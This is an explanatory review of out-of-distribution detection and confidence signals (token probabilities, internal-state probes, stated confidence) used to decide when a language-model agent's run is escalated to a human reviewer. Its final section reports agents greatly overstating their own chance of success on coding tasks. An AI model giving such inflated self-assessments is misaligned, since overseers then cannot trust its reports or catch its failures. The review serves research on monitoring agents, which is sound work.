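# Out-of-distribution detection for language-model agents: do confidence and consistency checks reliably trigger human review?

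## What makes a task unfamiliar to an agent, and how is a warning signal judged?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection attempts to recognise when an input differs from the data used to train or test a machine-learning system. The field developed around image classifiers but has since become a practical concern for language-model agents, programs in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. An agent should stop and call a person when a task is beyond its abilities, so it needs a signal to trigger that call. The main candidates are the probabilities the model assigns to each word piece it writes, the confidence it states when asked, and the agreement among several answers sampled for the same input. Judging these signals requires first defining what "unfamiliar" means for an agent and what counts as a good warning.

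Suppose a shop has fine-tuned its support agent on past refund conversations. A customer wants to return headphones she bought 40 days ago. The agent looks up the order with one tool, fetches the shop's 30-day policy with another, and writes a polite refusal. Each request to software is a tool call, and the whole sequence from the customer's first message to the agent's last is a run (papers often say "trajectory"). But a law that took effect last month gives buyers 60 days, so the refusal is wrong, even though every tool worked and the prose is as fluent as usual. The agent should have handed the run to a human colleague before sending the refusal, which is called escalation.

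*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Park et al., 2026) models a run as a chain of actions and observations on top of an environment state. Part of that state is the log of messages and tool results, which the agent reads in full. The rest is the company's database, which the agent sees only through tool calls. The new law is in neither the log nor the database. If the customer quotes the statute, her message at least looks new. Otherwise it looks like thousands of earlier messages, and only the correct answer has changed. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses the term "concept drift" for cases where associations a model learned no longer hold, as when an insult becomes slang for praise.

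### Unfamiliar compared with what?

For a classifier with known training data, the definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) is fairly clear. An input is OOD if it comes from a different distribution than the training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to compute a score for each new input from the trained network and reject the input if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. A popular score is the highest probability that the network gives to any class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) builds on the observation that trained networks tend to give higher top probabilities to familiar images than to unfamiliar ones.

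Researchers divide these differences, called distribution shift, into two kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the old labels still apply, as when a network trained on photographs of cats sees cartoon cats. In semantic shift, the inputs belong to a new class, as when a network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" sees an aeroplane and so cannot answer correctly.

Even in image classification, the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is unclear. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of small photographs in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step marks the point where the photographs become OOD. Guérin and colleagues note that a set of inputs could be called OOD once accuracy on it drops below a chosen level,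 but that rule can't determine which individual inputs are OOD.

That definition is hard to apply to language models, for two reasons given in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Developers train these models in stages (pretraining, fine-tuning on instructions, then training on preferences), and each stage has its own data. Developers also often keep the pretraining corpus private, so outsiders can't compare a new input with it. Wang and colleagues therefore define OOD relative to a stage. An input x is OOD for stage k if it is improbable under that stage's data, for instance if its probability falls below a threshold set for the stage. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary relative to the pretraining data but unusual relative to the instruction-tuning data. If the model fails on such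 a request, it has failed to follow an instruction, and more factual knowledge would not have helped.

*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine images and text, also starts from the difficulty that a model trained on web-scale data has no closed list of categories for an input to fall outside. Some researchers avoid this problem by studying a smaller case. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) tests a small model trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which contain almost no typing errors, so a misspelt word is clearly new to it. Nobody can do the same for a commercial model trained on much of the internet.

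So "unfamiliar" needs a stated reference, and there are at least four. The headphone case looks different against each. The training corpus probably covers consumer law at length, but not a statute passed after the corpus was collected. The fine-tuning set contains refund conversations, but none under the new rule. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses fine-tuning data as its reference and gives the example of an agent tuned on Delta's booking site that then has to handle Frontier's. The calibration set is the past runs used to set the threshold for calling a person. The tested workload is the set of tasks on which the shop measured its agent's success rate.

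The calibration set and the tested workload are the more useful references for deployers, who actually have them. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) leave room for this reading in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, where they extend OOD detection to tasks outside a model's "expected operational domain". A deployer can check a claim such as "this request resembles none of the 5,000 tickets we tested on", although labelling real tasks this way is harder than it sounds.

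### Where the novelty comes from

A task can be unfamiliar because of its subject matter, such as a new law, a new product line, or a disease first described after the model's training ended. It can also be unfamiliar because of its wording, as when a customer buries an ordinary refund request in a long complaint about the courier or phrases it as a rhetorical question. A capable model should handle such requests correctly, so a detector that reacts to odd phrasing will flag runs that were going well.

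Unlike a classifier, an agent can also face unfamiliar tools and environments. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, built a sandbox of map queries and small calculations to vary these one at a time. They replaced meaningful tool names with strings like Tool_2A3D. They made a tool return an empty value without an error message. They also kept one tool's name and interface but changed its documented rule, so that it multiplied by 0.1 instead of the 0.5 used in training. This last change is the hardest for a warning signal to catch, because the call looks the same as before. Agents performed worse under such shifts whether they had been trained on worked examples or by reinforcement learning. The underlying model was small, at seven billion parameters, and the tasks were synthetic, so the results support the claim that these shifts do harm but give little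 evidence of how much they harm a large current agent.

New tools also make a monitor's evidence harder to interpret. In an example from *Toolcompass* (2026), an agent that has learned to search for products on Amazon should be able to apply that skill to searching for songs on Spotify. It may need a few failed calls to learn how the new tool behaves, and these look a lot like the failed calls of an agent that is stuck.

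An agent can also make a familiar task unfamiliar through its own mistakes. Suppose the support agent misreads the order date at its second step while handling an ordinary request. Eight steps later, its history contains a refused refund, an apology and a half-issued voucher, a combination that appeared in no training conversation. Lv and colleagues call such shifts cascading because an error at one step enters the history on which all later steps depend. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes one version of this, called self-conditioning, in which a model's past errors in its context lead to further errors. Showing a model only its most recent turns reduced the effect, while asking it to check its own work did not fully eliminate it.

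*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises research in which self-conditioning appeared regardless of model size but disappeared when the model reasoned at length before answering. The tasks were dictionary lookups and running sums, which are quite different from a refund dispute, but the result suggests that an unusual history does not necessarily cause a reasoning model to make mistakes.

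Familiarity can therefore change during a run, so it describes a particular moment rather than the whole task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, similarly argues that an interactive model's behaviour partly determines the data it meets, so checking its robustness is more like monitoring a changing system than certifying a fixed classifier.

### Unfamiliar and wrong are different things

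An agent can succeed or fail on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The invented figures below show how 1,000 runs by the shop's agent might divide.

| | Run succeeds | Run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar task | 810 runs, e.g. an ordinary refund to the right card | 90 runs, e.g. an ordinary refund to the wrong card |
| Unfamiliar task | 40 runs, e.g. a question about a new product, answered correctly from the catalogue | 60 runs, e.g. a return under the new law, refused |

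An OOD detector is meant to flag the unfamiliar runs in the bottom row, while a failure predictor is meant to flag the failing runs in the right-hand column. A flawless OOD detector would flag the shop's 100 unfamiliar runs, of which 60 fail. Its precision for failures, the share of flagged runs that fail, would be 60%. Its recall for failures, the share of failing runs that it flags, would be 60 out of 150, or 40%. It would miss the other 90 failures because those runs were familiar. A flawless failure predictor would flag all 150 failing runs and none of the 40 unfamiliar successes, so it would catch only 60 of the 100 unfamiliar runs. A recall figure therefore means little unless readers know whether it counts failures or unfamiliar runs.

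Guérin and colleagues ran this thought experiment on real image data. They combined familiar test images with 27 sets of unfamiliar ones, simulated a detector that separated them perfectly, and counted how many of two networks' errors it caught. Median recall for errors was below 0.93 when the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, and lower still for altered images and images manipulated to fool the network. Precision on new classes was 1, but only because a classifier cannot be right about a class it has no label for. Agents aren't limited to a fixed list of answers and can correctly use a tool they have never seen by reading its documentation, so a perfect OOD detector would probably raise more false alarms for an agent than it did in the new-class tests.

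People often use a model's uncertainty about its answer as a sign that the input is unfamiliar, but Li and colleagues argue that this answers a different question. A photograph containing both a dog and a ball, for example, is a normal training image, but the classifier is unsure which label to give it. When they compared such images with unfamiliar ones, confidence scores separated the two groups only a little better than chance. A network may also confidently label an unfamiliar image, such as an aeroplane, as a dog. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, the usual confidence scores also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

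In their language example, Li and colleagues took a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with 96% accuracy on its home dataset, and gave it sentence pairs from a different dataset called SNLI. Over 95% of these passed as familiar, which is a failure of detection by their definition. But SNLI poses the same kind of question in somewhat different material, and the model's confidence there may have been quite justified. If all those pairs had been sent for human review, the reviewer might reasonably have questioned the need to check them.

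Reviewers mostly need a failure predictor, because their time is limited and a run that goes well doesn't need their help. A team can't assume that a good OOD detector will also predict failures well. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which techniques optimised for OOD detection generally did worse at detecting failures, and Guérin and colleagues found that the ranking of six monitors changed with the criterion.

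OOD detection is still useful because a failure predictor has been tested only on the kinds of task in its past runs. Its score for a task involving the new law may be sensible or badly wrong, and nobody has checked which. Evidence that a task is unfamiliar therefore helps reviewers decide how far to trust the failure score, even when it does little to predict how the run will end. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate classifiers jointly on failure prediction and OOD detection, using a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, instead of reporting the two separately, as is common. Published work on agents focuses mostly on predicting failure, and good results there do not show that a method can recognise unfamiliar tasks.

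### Putting numbers on a warning signal

Most signals end up as a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each run. The score is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that 80% of runs scored 0.8 succeed. If only 50 out of 100 such runs succeed, the agent is overconfident by 0.30.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. One sorts the runs into bands of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and success rate in each band, and weights each band by its share of the runs:

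ECE = Σ (runs in band ÷ all runs) × |success rate in band − mean confidence in band|

If another 100 runs each have a confidence of 0.6 and 60 of them succeed, their gap is zero, so the ECE over these and the 100 overconfident runs is 0.15. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the result depends on how the confidence scale is divided into bands, sometimes enough to change which method scores best.

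The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so it doesn't require grouping runs into bands. Lower is better. For the 100 runs where the agent stated 0.8 confidence and succeeded 50 times, each success contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and each failure 0.8² = 0.64, for an average of 0.34. If the agent had stated 0.5 on every run, its score would have been 0.25.

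AUROC ignores the values and looks only at the order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Suppose two runs that succeed have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two that fail have 0.7 and 0.3. Of the four possible pairs, three are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. For a sense of what agents achieve, Oh and colleagues tested token-probability measures and stated confidence on the retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with the models GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. AUROC for predicting whether a run would succeed ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. (Studies of OOD detection use the same statistic for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which is a different task.)

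A trigger sends a run to a person if its confidence score falls below a threshold. Suppose 20 of 100 runs will fail, and a threshold of 0.7 flags 30 runs, including 12 of the failures. Recall for failures is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision is 12 out of 30, or 40%, and would drop if failures were rarer. Coverage, the share of runs that the agent finishes without review, is 70%. Of those 70 runs, 8 fail, or about 11%, compared with 20% without a trigger. Raising the threshold can only keep recall the same or increase it, and any increase in recall lowers coverage.

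None of these measures can replace the others, and calibration is the most likely to mislead. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs and always states a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its confidence is useless as a trigger for review, because a threshold above 0.8 flags every run, any other threshold flags none, and the AUROC is 0.5. Lin and colleagues note more generally that a constant forecast can be calibrated and still give no information about which predictions are right.

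Suppose a second agent has the same success rate but states 0.99 on every run that succeeds and 0.90 on every run that fails. Its ECE is poor, at about 0.19, or 0.17 if both scores fall in one band, because the runs at 0.90 never succeed. Yet a threshold of 0.95 catches every failure with no false alarms. The Brier score is nearly the same for the two agents, at 0.160 for the constant one and 0.162 for the other. It depends on both calibration and the ability to tell good runs from bad, and the second agent's better separation almost exactly offsets its worse calibration. For a trigger, separation matters more. Calibration matters when someone has to use the score as a probability, for example to weigh the expected harm of an error against the effort of a review. Relabelling the scores can often repair calibration afterwards, but it cannot make a constant score separate good runs from bad.

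### Missing knowledge and unclear requests

Low confidence does not say what is wrong. The textbook division is between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more information about the world, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the task itself. Lin and colleagues give the formal version. Imagine many models that all fit the training data, and average their predictions for one input. The spread (entropy) of that average splits into two parts:

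total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between the models

If all the models in an ensemble are uncertain in the same way, the task is ambiguous. If each is confident but their answers differ, the training data did not determine the answer, so knowledge is missing. A deployed language model is a single model with no others to compare it with, so the disagreement term is zero and all the uncertainty is counted as ambiguity, even when the real cause is missing knowledge. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as small ensembles or asking a model to answer several clarified versions of a question.

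Li and colleagues argue that missing knowledge is not the same as unfamiliarity. If a classifier had unlimited training data of the familiar kind, the disagreement between plausible models would shrink to nothing, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

The difference determines what the agent should do next. A customer with two open orders might write "cancel my order", and an agent sampled five times might cancel the headphones three times and the keyboard twice. Under the new law, it might show the same split, refusing the refund three times and granting it twice. With the ambiguous order, the agent should ask the customer which one she means, which is all a reviewer could do too. Asking the customer can't settle the refund question, so the agent has to look up the statute or pass the run to somebody who knows it.

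## What do token probabilities and internal states reveal?

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, then picks an entry. Because the model already computes these probabilities to write text, a warning signal built from them takes almost no extra computation. The model computes them from its internal states, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Some detectors use those states directly.

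### From token probabilities to a score

Take a four-token reply from the shop's support agent, "Your refund was refused", with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5. Each is the probability of that token given the conversation and the tokens before it. Multiplying them gives the sequence probability:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.342

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the text gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, and a hundred tokens at the same probability have a product of 0.006. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) describes this decline as exponential in the length of the text. A trigger based on the raw product would therefore mostly send long replies to reviewers.

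In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) popularised the usual correction, which replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For four tokens that is the fourth root of 0.342, or 0.76. Many papers instead report perplexity, the reciprocal of this mean (here 1.31), which is lower for more predictable text. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls this length normalisation an ad-hoc solution, and *Semantic Uncertainty* notes that it assumes a long answer is on average no more uncertain than a short one. That assumption is doubtful for agents, since a ten-step run has more steps that can fail than a single lookup.

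An average can also hide a single low-probability token. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the last, say a digit of the order number, has 0.05, the length-normalised value is still 0.96. A reply in which every token had a probability of 0.96 would score the same. TokenSAR addresses this by giving more weight to tokens whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence.

Mean token entropy uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written, not only the one it chose. At each position the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p over the vocabulary, and the score is the average over positions. In the refund reply, "refused" had a probability of 0.5. If the other 0.5 was all on "approved", the entropy at that position is 1 bit. If it was spread evenly over five words such as "denied", "declined" and "rejected", the entropy is 2.16 bits. The second case has more than twice the entropy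 of the first, even though the customer gets the same message whichever word the agent picks, while in the first case the two words are opposite decisions.

A fourth score, P(True), avoids some of these problems by asking the model to grade its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, then showed it the question and answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to "True", so the model doesn't have to write a number. Because the probability of this one token reflects any doubt about the whole answer, the answer's length no longer distorts the score directly.

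With models of up to 52 billion parameters, P(True) distinguished right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic and code, and it worked better when the prompt also contained several other answers sampled from the model. Calibration was good with worked examples in the prompt and worse without them. Kadavath and colleagues also noted that models tend to rate their own answers as too plausible.

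How well P(True) works depends heavily on the model. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on three sets of reasoning questions. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong was 0.68 to 0.73 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model it was 0.39 to 0.51, which is roughly at chance or worse.

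### Why probable text can be wrong or unfamiliar

Token probabilities measure how predictable a piece of text is in its context. A correct answer can be improbable because there are many ways to phrase it. For example, Kadavath and colleagues point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability even though they name the same man. Their models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they only had to pick a letter, but the researchers would not have expected this if the models couldn't see the options. An agent's choice of tool is a bit like a multiple-choice question because it picks from a fixed list, but its messages to customers and the text it passes to the tools are free-form.

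An incorrect answer can also be highly probable. In the headphone case, the agent correctly infers a refusal from the outdated 30-day policy in its context, so there is no reason to expect its probabilities to drop. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that introspection on a model cannot estimate the uncertainty that comes from its tools and environment.

A model can produce predictable text on an unfamiliar task. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC articles and then gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Perplexity separated the new articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of 0.424, which is worse than guessing, so the model was generally more confident on the unfamiliar articles. Some of its summaries of CNN articles were just the sentence "All images are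 copyrighted", and a stock phrase like that can easily be more predictable than a real summary. Perplexity did much better on inputs very different from news, with an AUROC of 0.909 on stories from Reddit.

Later training can also change the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences seemed miscalibrated until the researchers rescaled the probabilities with a single adjustment. Token entropy can also stop being a useful warning sign after reinforcement learning. A threshold set on one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

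### Measuring the distance from familiar text

One way to make probabilities say more about familiarity is to compare two models. A ticket that contains a rare surname and a long serial number is improbable under any model, even if the shop sees such tickets every day. A likelihood ratio cancels what is improbable in general:

score = log probability under a general model − log probability under the tuned model

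Suppose the serial-number ticket has log probabilities of −200 under the general model and −170 under the shop's fine-tuned one. Its score is −30, so it fits the shop's data much better than it fits text in general. A short question about income tax might have log probabilities of −90 and −95, for a score of +5. The tax question doesn't belong in the shop's data, even though the tuned model gives it a far higher probability than the ticket. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object that such methods need a lot of computing resources because they use two models, and that they rely on the general model covering every anomaly that might turn up.

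Ren and colleagues introduced a different approach for models that generate text, based on internal states. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. They averaged the token vectors of each text, did this for 10,000 familiar texts, and recorded the mean μ of the results and their covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. For a new text with average vector z, the score is the Mahalanobis distance:

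distance = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar texts vary little. Moving one unit adds 0.25 to the distance along a direction where their standard deviation is 2, and 100 where it is 0.1. Ren and colleagues then subtracted the distance to a broad sample of web text, so a negative score means that the new text is more like the familiar texts than like general web text.

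For the CNN and Daily Mail articles that perplexity missed, this relative distance had an AUROC of 0.828 when computed on the input and 0.958 when computed on the summary. A simple classifier trained to tell home vectors from web vectors reached 0.997 on the input. These figures measure only how well each method recognises unfamiliar inputs, because the labels record only which dataset a text came from. Perplexity was a reasonable guide to which summaries to show for familiar articles, but combining it with the distance score worked better for unfamiliar ones.

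Dataset labels can mislead, though. In the translation tests, the relative distance on the input scored only 0.389 for legal text, which was labeled unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues found that this set had the highest single-word overlap with the training data, at 48.8%, so the legal text may not have been very unfamiliar and the detector may have been right.

Averaging token vectors loses information. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so comparing averages cannot distinguish them. The paper's method learns a set of weight vectors from familiar texts. For each vector, it selects the best-matching tokens in the new text and in the whole familiar collection. The score is the sum, across all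 vectors, of the differences between these two selections.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the BBC experiment and set the threshold so that 95% of BBC articles passed as familiar. On average, 4.7% of unfamiliar inputs also passed, compared with 27.8% for the next best method. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share fell from 74% to 13%. The researchers trained the detector only on familiar texts in this test, but used some general web text to choose its settings.

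Detection was much harder in English-to-French translation, where about 70% of unfamiliar texts still passed in the best case. On computing texts, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.91 for Hofmann and colleagues but 0.34 for Ren and colleagues, although both used texts from the same public collection. The two teams had trained their own translators, one for 100,000 steps and the other for 2 million, which may explain the difference. If so, perplexity is an unreliable sign of unfamiliar text even within one task.

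The models in these tests were specialised summarisers and translators with narrow training data. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, a small general language model that has the same basic design as the models behind agents and was trained on a broad public corpus. On this model, mean AUROC was 0.87 for AP-OOD, 0.78 for perplexity and 0.68 for plain Mahalanobis distance. As in the earlier tests, many unfamiliar inputs were missed, and even AP-OOD let 56% of them pass. A model with 160 million parameters is also tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a large agent.

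### Checking inputs without looking inside the model

*Trust the Typical* measures distance with separate encoders, small models that turn a text into a vector, so it uses nothing from the model it protects. Ganguly and colleagues collected about 40,000 harmless prompts as a reference set and ran each through three encoders. For each new prompt, they computed four numbers per encoder describing its neighbourhood, such as whether the new prompt is as close to some reference prompt as that reference prompt's nearest neighbours are. A statistical model fitted to harmless text then turned the twelve numbers into a score.

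The labels in these experiments mark harmful text, which is different from unfamiliar text or text that the model answers wrongly. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, a threshold that caught 95% of harmful texts also flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts. The best rival, the moderation service Perspective API, flagged 52%. The detector did worse on some tests of dangerous requests. On one of them, XSTest, its two versions had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.68.

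The best figures may not show that the methods detect harm, because the harmful texts came from the test collections and the harmless ones from the researchers' own reference sources. A detector could do well partly by telling tweets from instructions. When Ganguly and colleagues took preferred and rejected answers from the same dataset of conversations, every method performed at about chance level. They attribute this to the preferred answers also containing toxic language. They did get an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests disguised as innocent study questions, which is some evidence that the methods do more than distinguish between kinds of text.

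For the shop, the design is more interesting than these scores because the shop could use its 5,000 tested tickets as the reference set. In the researchers' tests, about 1,000 examples were enough for an AUROC of around 0.9. A request for tax advice would probably stand out, but the headphone customer's message probably would not unless she quoted the new law.

### An OOD method that finds wrong answers

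Liu and colleagues took two detectors from image classification and used them to find hallucinations, which in their paper means incorrect answers. They treat each token as a classification, with the whole vocabulary as the list of classes. The model multiplies its final internal vector by a set of weights for each token, and the token with the highest result is its top choice. One detector, fDBD, asks how far the vector would have to move before another token became the top choice. For a single alternative this is approximately:

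distance = gap between the two tokens' results ÷ length of the difference between their weight vectors

If "approved" had been almost as likely as "refused" in the agent's reply, this distance would be small. The detector averages the distance over the most likely alternatives, then over all the tokens in the answer. A second detector, NCI, measures how closely the internal vector aligns with the weights of the top token.

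On commonsense and mathematical questions, fDBD had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.76 with the Llama model and 0.72 to 0.78 with the Qwen model. These were 0.03 to 0.11 higher than perplexity's, and fDBD barely slowed the model down. Its advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where answers are a few tokens long, so fDBD may help less with an agent's short tool calls than with the agent's written reasoning.

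These figures are for detecting wrong answers. Although the method came from out-of-distribution detection, little of what remains in it could recognise an unfamiliar question. The original detectors compare each input with the average internal vector of the training data. Usually only a language model's developer can compute that average, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with the point at which the model's scores for all tokens would be as equal as possible. For the Llama model, this point is a vector of zeros. In the NCI detector, it worked better than an average taken from real training questions for the test, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.63. Without a reference set, the method measures how close the model came to writing something else, and a model can be far from any alternative even on a question unlike anything it has seen.

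### Predicting whether an agent will succeed

The detectors described so far judge a single input or answer. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tried to predict the outcome of whole runs from internal states. They tested three small open coding models (6.7 to 14 billion parameters) on 200 Linux command-line tasks, 1,014 SQL database queries and 971 Python exercises from the InterCode benchmarks. An agent had at most ten turns, and automatic checks labelled each run a success or a failure. The labels don't record whether a task was unfamiliar to the model.

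The Action Representation Probe takes the model's final-layer vector at the end of each action, such as a shell command, and averages these vectors over the run. It leaves out the closing "submit" command so that the probe cannot rely on how the run ends. A standard statistical method compresses the average to 64 numbers, and a logistic regression trained on past runs uses them to estimate the probability of success. Latent Trajectory Dynamics instead uses 28 numbers that describe how the internal state moves during the run, such as how far it jumps between reasoning and action or how directly it travels from start to finish.

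Mammen and colleagues compared these with two methods based on token probabilities. One averages the probabilities over the run. The other, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, gives a classifier 48 features that describe how the probabilities change from step to step. The table shows the range of AUROC for predicting success across the three models.

| Method | Command line | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
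| Average token probability | 0.48–0.63 | 0.45–0.70 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.58–0.74 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.65–0.68 |
| Latent Trajectory Dynamics | 0.63–0.76 | 0.62–0.79 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Action Representation Probe | 0.65–0.81 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.71–0.78 |

Average token probability was close to useless in several settings. With the DeepSeek model on Python tasks, it was almost perfectly calibrated (ECE 0.002) but barely separated good runs from bad ones (AUROC 0.52). The action probe was best in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The evidence for Latent Trajectory Dynamics is weaker. The paper presents both internal methods as consistent improvements, but Latent Trajectory Dynamics did worse than Holistic Trajectory Calibration in four of the nine combinations.

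The study doesn't test probes in an unfamiliar environment. Mammen and colleagues divided each benchmark's tasks into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. A probe trained on SQL runs was therefore always tested on other SQL runs, never on command-line runs. Kadavath and colleagues give a reason for caution about this kind of transfer. They trained a classifier on trivia to predict whether a model could answer a question, and it retained some ability on maths and code, but its probabilities there were poorly calibrated.

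The probe's reported accuracy also depends on averaging over all of a run's actions, which is possible only after the agent has finished. Mammen and colleagues suggest applying the probe before each action takes effect, so that a person could step in, but a score based on only the first two commands might be much less accurate.

### Which signals need access to the model

Most companies that rent out closed models return the text but not the model's internal states. This rules out Mahalanobis distance on the model's own vectors, AP-OOD in the form tested, both of Liu and colleagues' detectors, and both of Mammen and colleagues' methods. A deployer with an open model can use all of them, but may have to modify the software that runs it because, as Mammen and colleagues explain, fast serving systems discard intermediate states as soon as they produce a token. Mammen and colleagues obtained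 theirs by running the recorded text through the model a second time, and estimate that a live probe would add less than 0.05 milliseconds per action.

Sequence probability and its length-normalised version need only the probabilities of the tokens the model generated. Not all providers return these, and availability can vary between models from the same provider. Exact token entropy needs the probabilities of the entire vocabulary, so a deployer who receives only the top few alternatives has to approximate it. A likelihood ratio needs two models that can score the same input. P(True) needs the probability of one word. If that is unavailable, the deployer can ask for the true-or-false verdict many times and count the answers, but this takes many more calls.

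A detector with its own encoders works with any model because it needs only the text. But it doesn't measure whether the agent gave "refused" and "approved" similar probabilities, and it gives a request the same score whether a strong or a weak model will handle it.

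## How much does an agent's stated confidence tell?

The easiest signal to collect is a number the agent writes itself. A deployer adds a line to the prompt, such as "rate your chance of success from 0 to 100", and reads the reply. This works with any model that returns text, including closed models whose providers don't share token probabilities or internal states.

### Asking for a number

A deployer can ask for a confidence rating at several points in a run. Before the work starts, the shop's support agent has only the customer's message. Partway through, it also has its own steps and the tool results, and at the end it also has the finished refusal. The agent can rate its own run in the same conversation, or the deployer can show the material to a second instance of the same model with a different prompt. The second instance has a fresh context but the same training, so it probably shares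 the agent's gaps in knowledge. If the training data didn't cover the 60-day law, both instances are likely to approve the refusal.

The stated number is generated text like the rest of the reply. When a model writes "Confidence: 80", it might have given a probability of 0.3 to "80" and 0.25 to "90", so a second request could easily return 90. P(True) avoids this problem because it uses the probability of a word directly. A model that writes "80" won't necessarily succeed in 80% of such cases unless training has taught it to use the number that way. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, obtained a wide range of numbers for the same questions just by adding notes to the prompt that suggested different levels of confidence.

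### What agents stated on 100 coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can predict their own success. The study used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that need changes to 107 lines across four files on average. Three models from late 2025 attempted the tasks, and automatic tests checked whether each patch (set of code changes) worked. A second instance of the same model, which could read the code but not the test results, then estimated the chance of success.

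The researchers asked for this estimate in four ways. The "before" estimate used only the task description and the original code. The "mid-run" estimates came after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps. The "after" estimate came from a review of the finished patch. The "adversarial" estimate also came from a review of the finished patch, but the reviewer was told to look for bugs first.

The table gives the averages for all estimates except the mid-run ones. AUROC measures how well the estimates separate successful runs from failed ones, and the paper's 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

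| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Stated before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Stated after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Stated after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

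All three models greatly overestimated their success. After reviewing the finished patch, they predicted success rates of 73% against an actual 35%, 77% against 22%, and 61% against 27%. In these standard reviews, 72% of the estimates for failed runs were 0.7 or higher, so a trigger that called for human review only below 0.7 would have missed most failures. Faulty tests that reject correct patches may explain some of the gap, but it would take many such errors to produce a difference of 34 to 55 percentage points.

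The AUROC values matter more for a trigger, and they are poor. Only one of the seven intervals lies entirely above 0.5. The intervals are wide because each model solved only 22 to 35 of the tasks, so the models may have a modest ability to tell good runs from bad, but a strong ability is unlikely for these models on these tasks.

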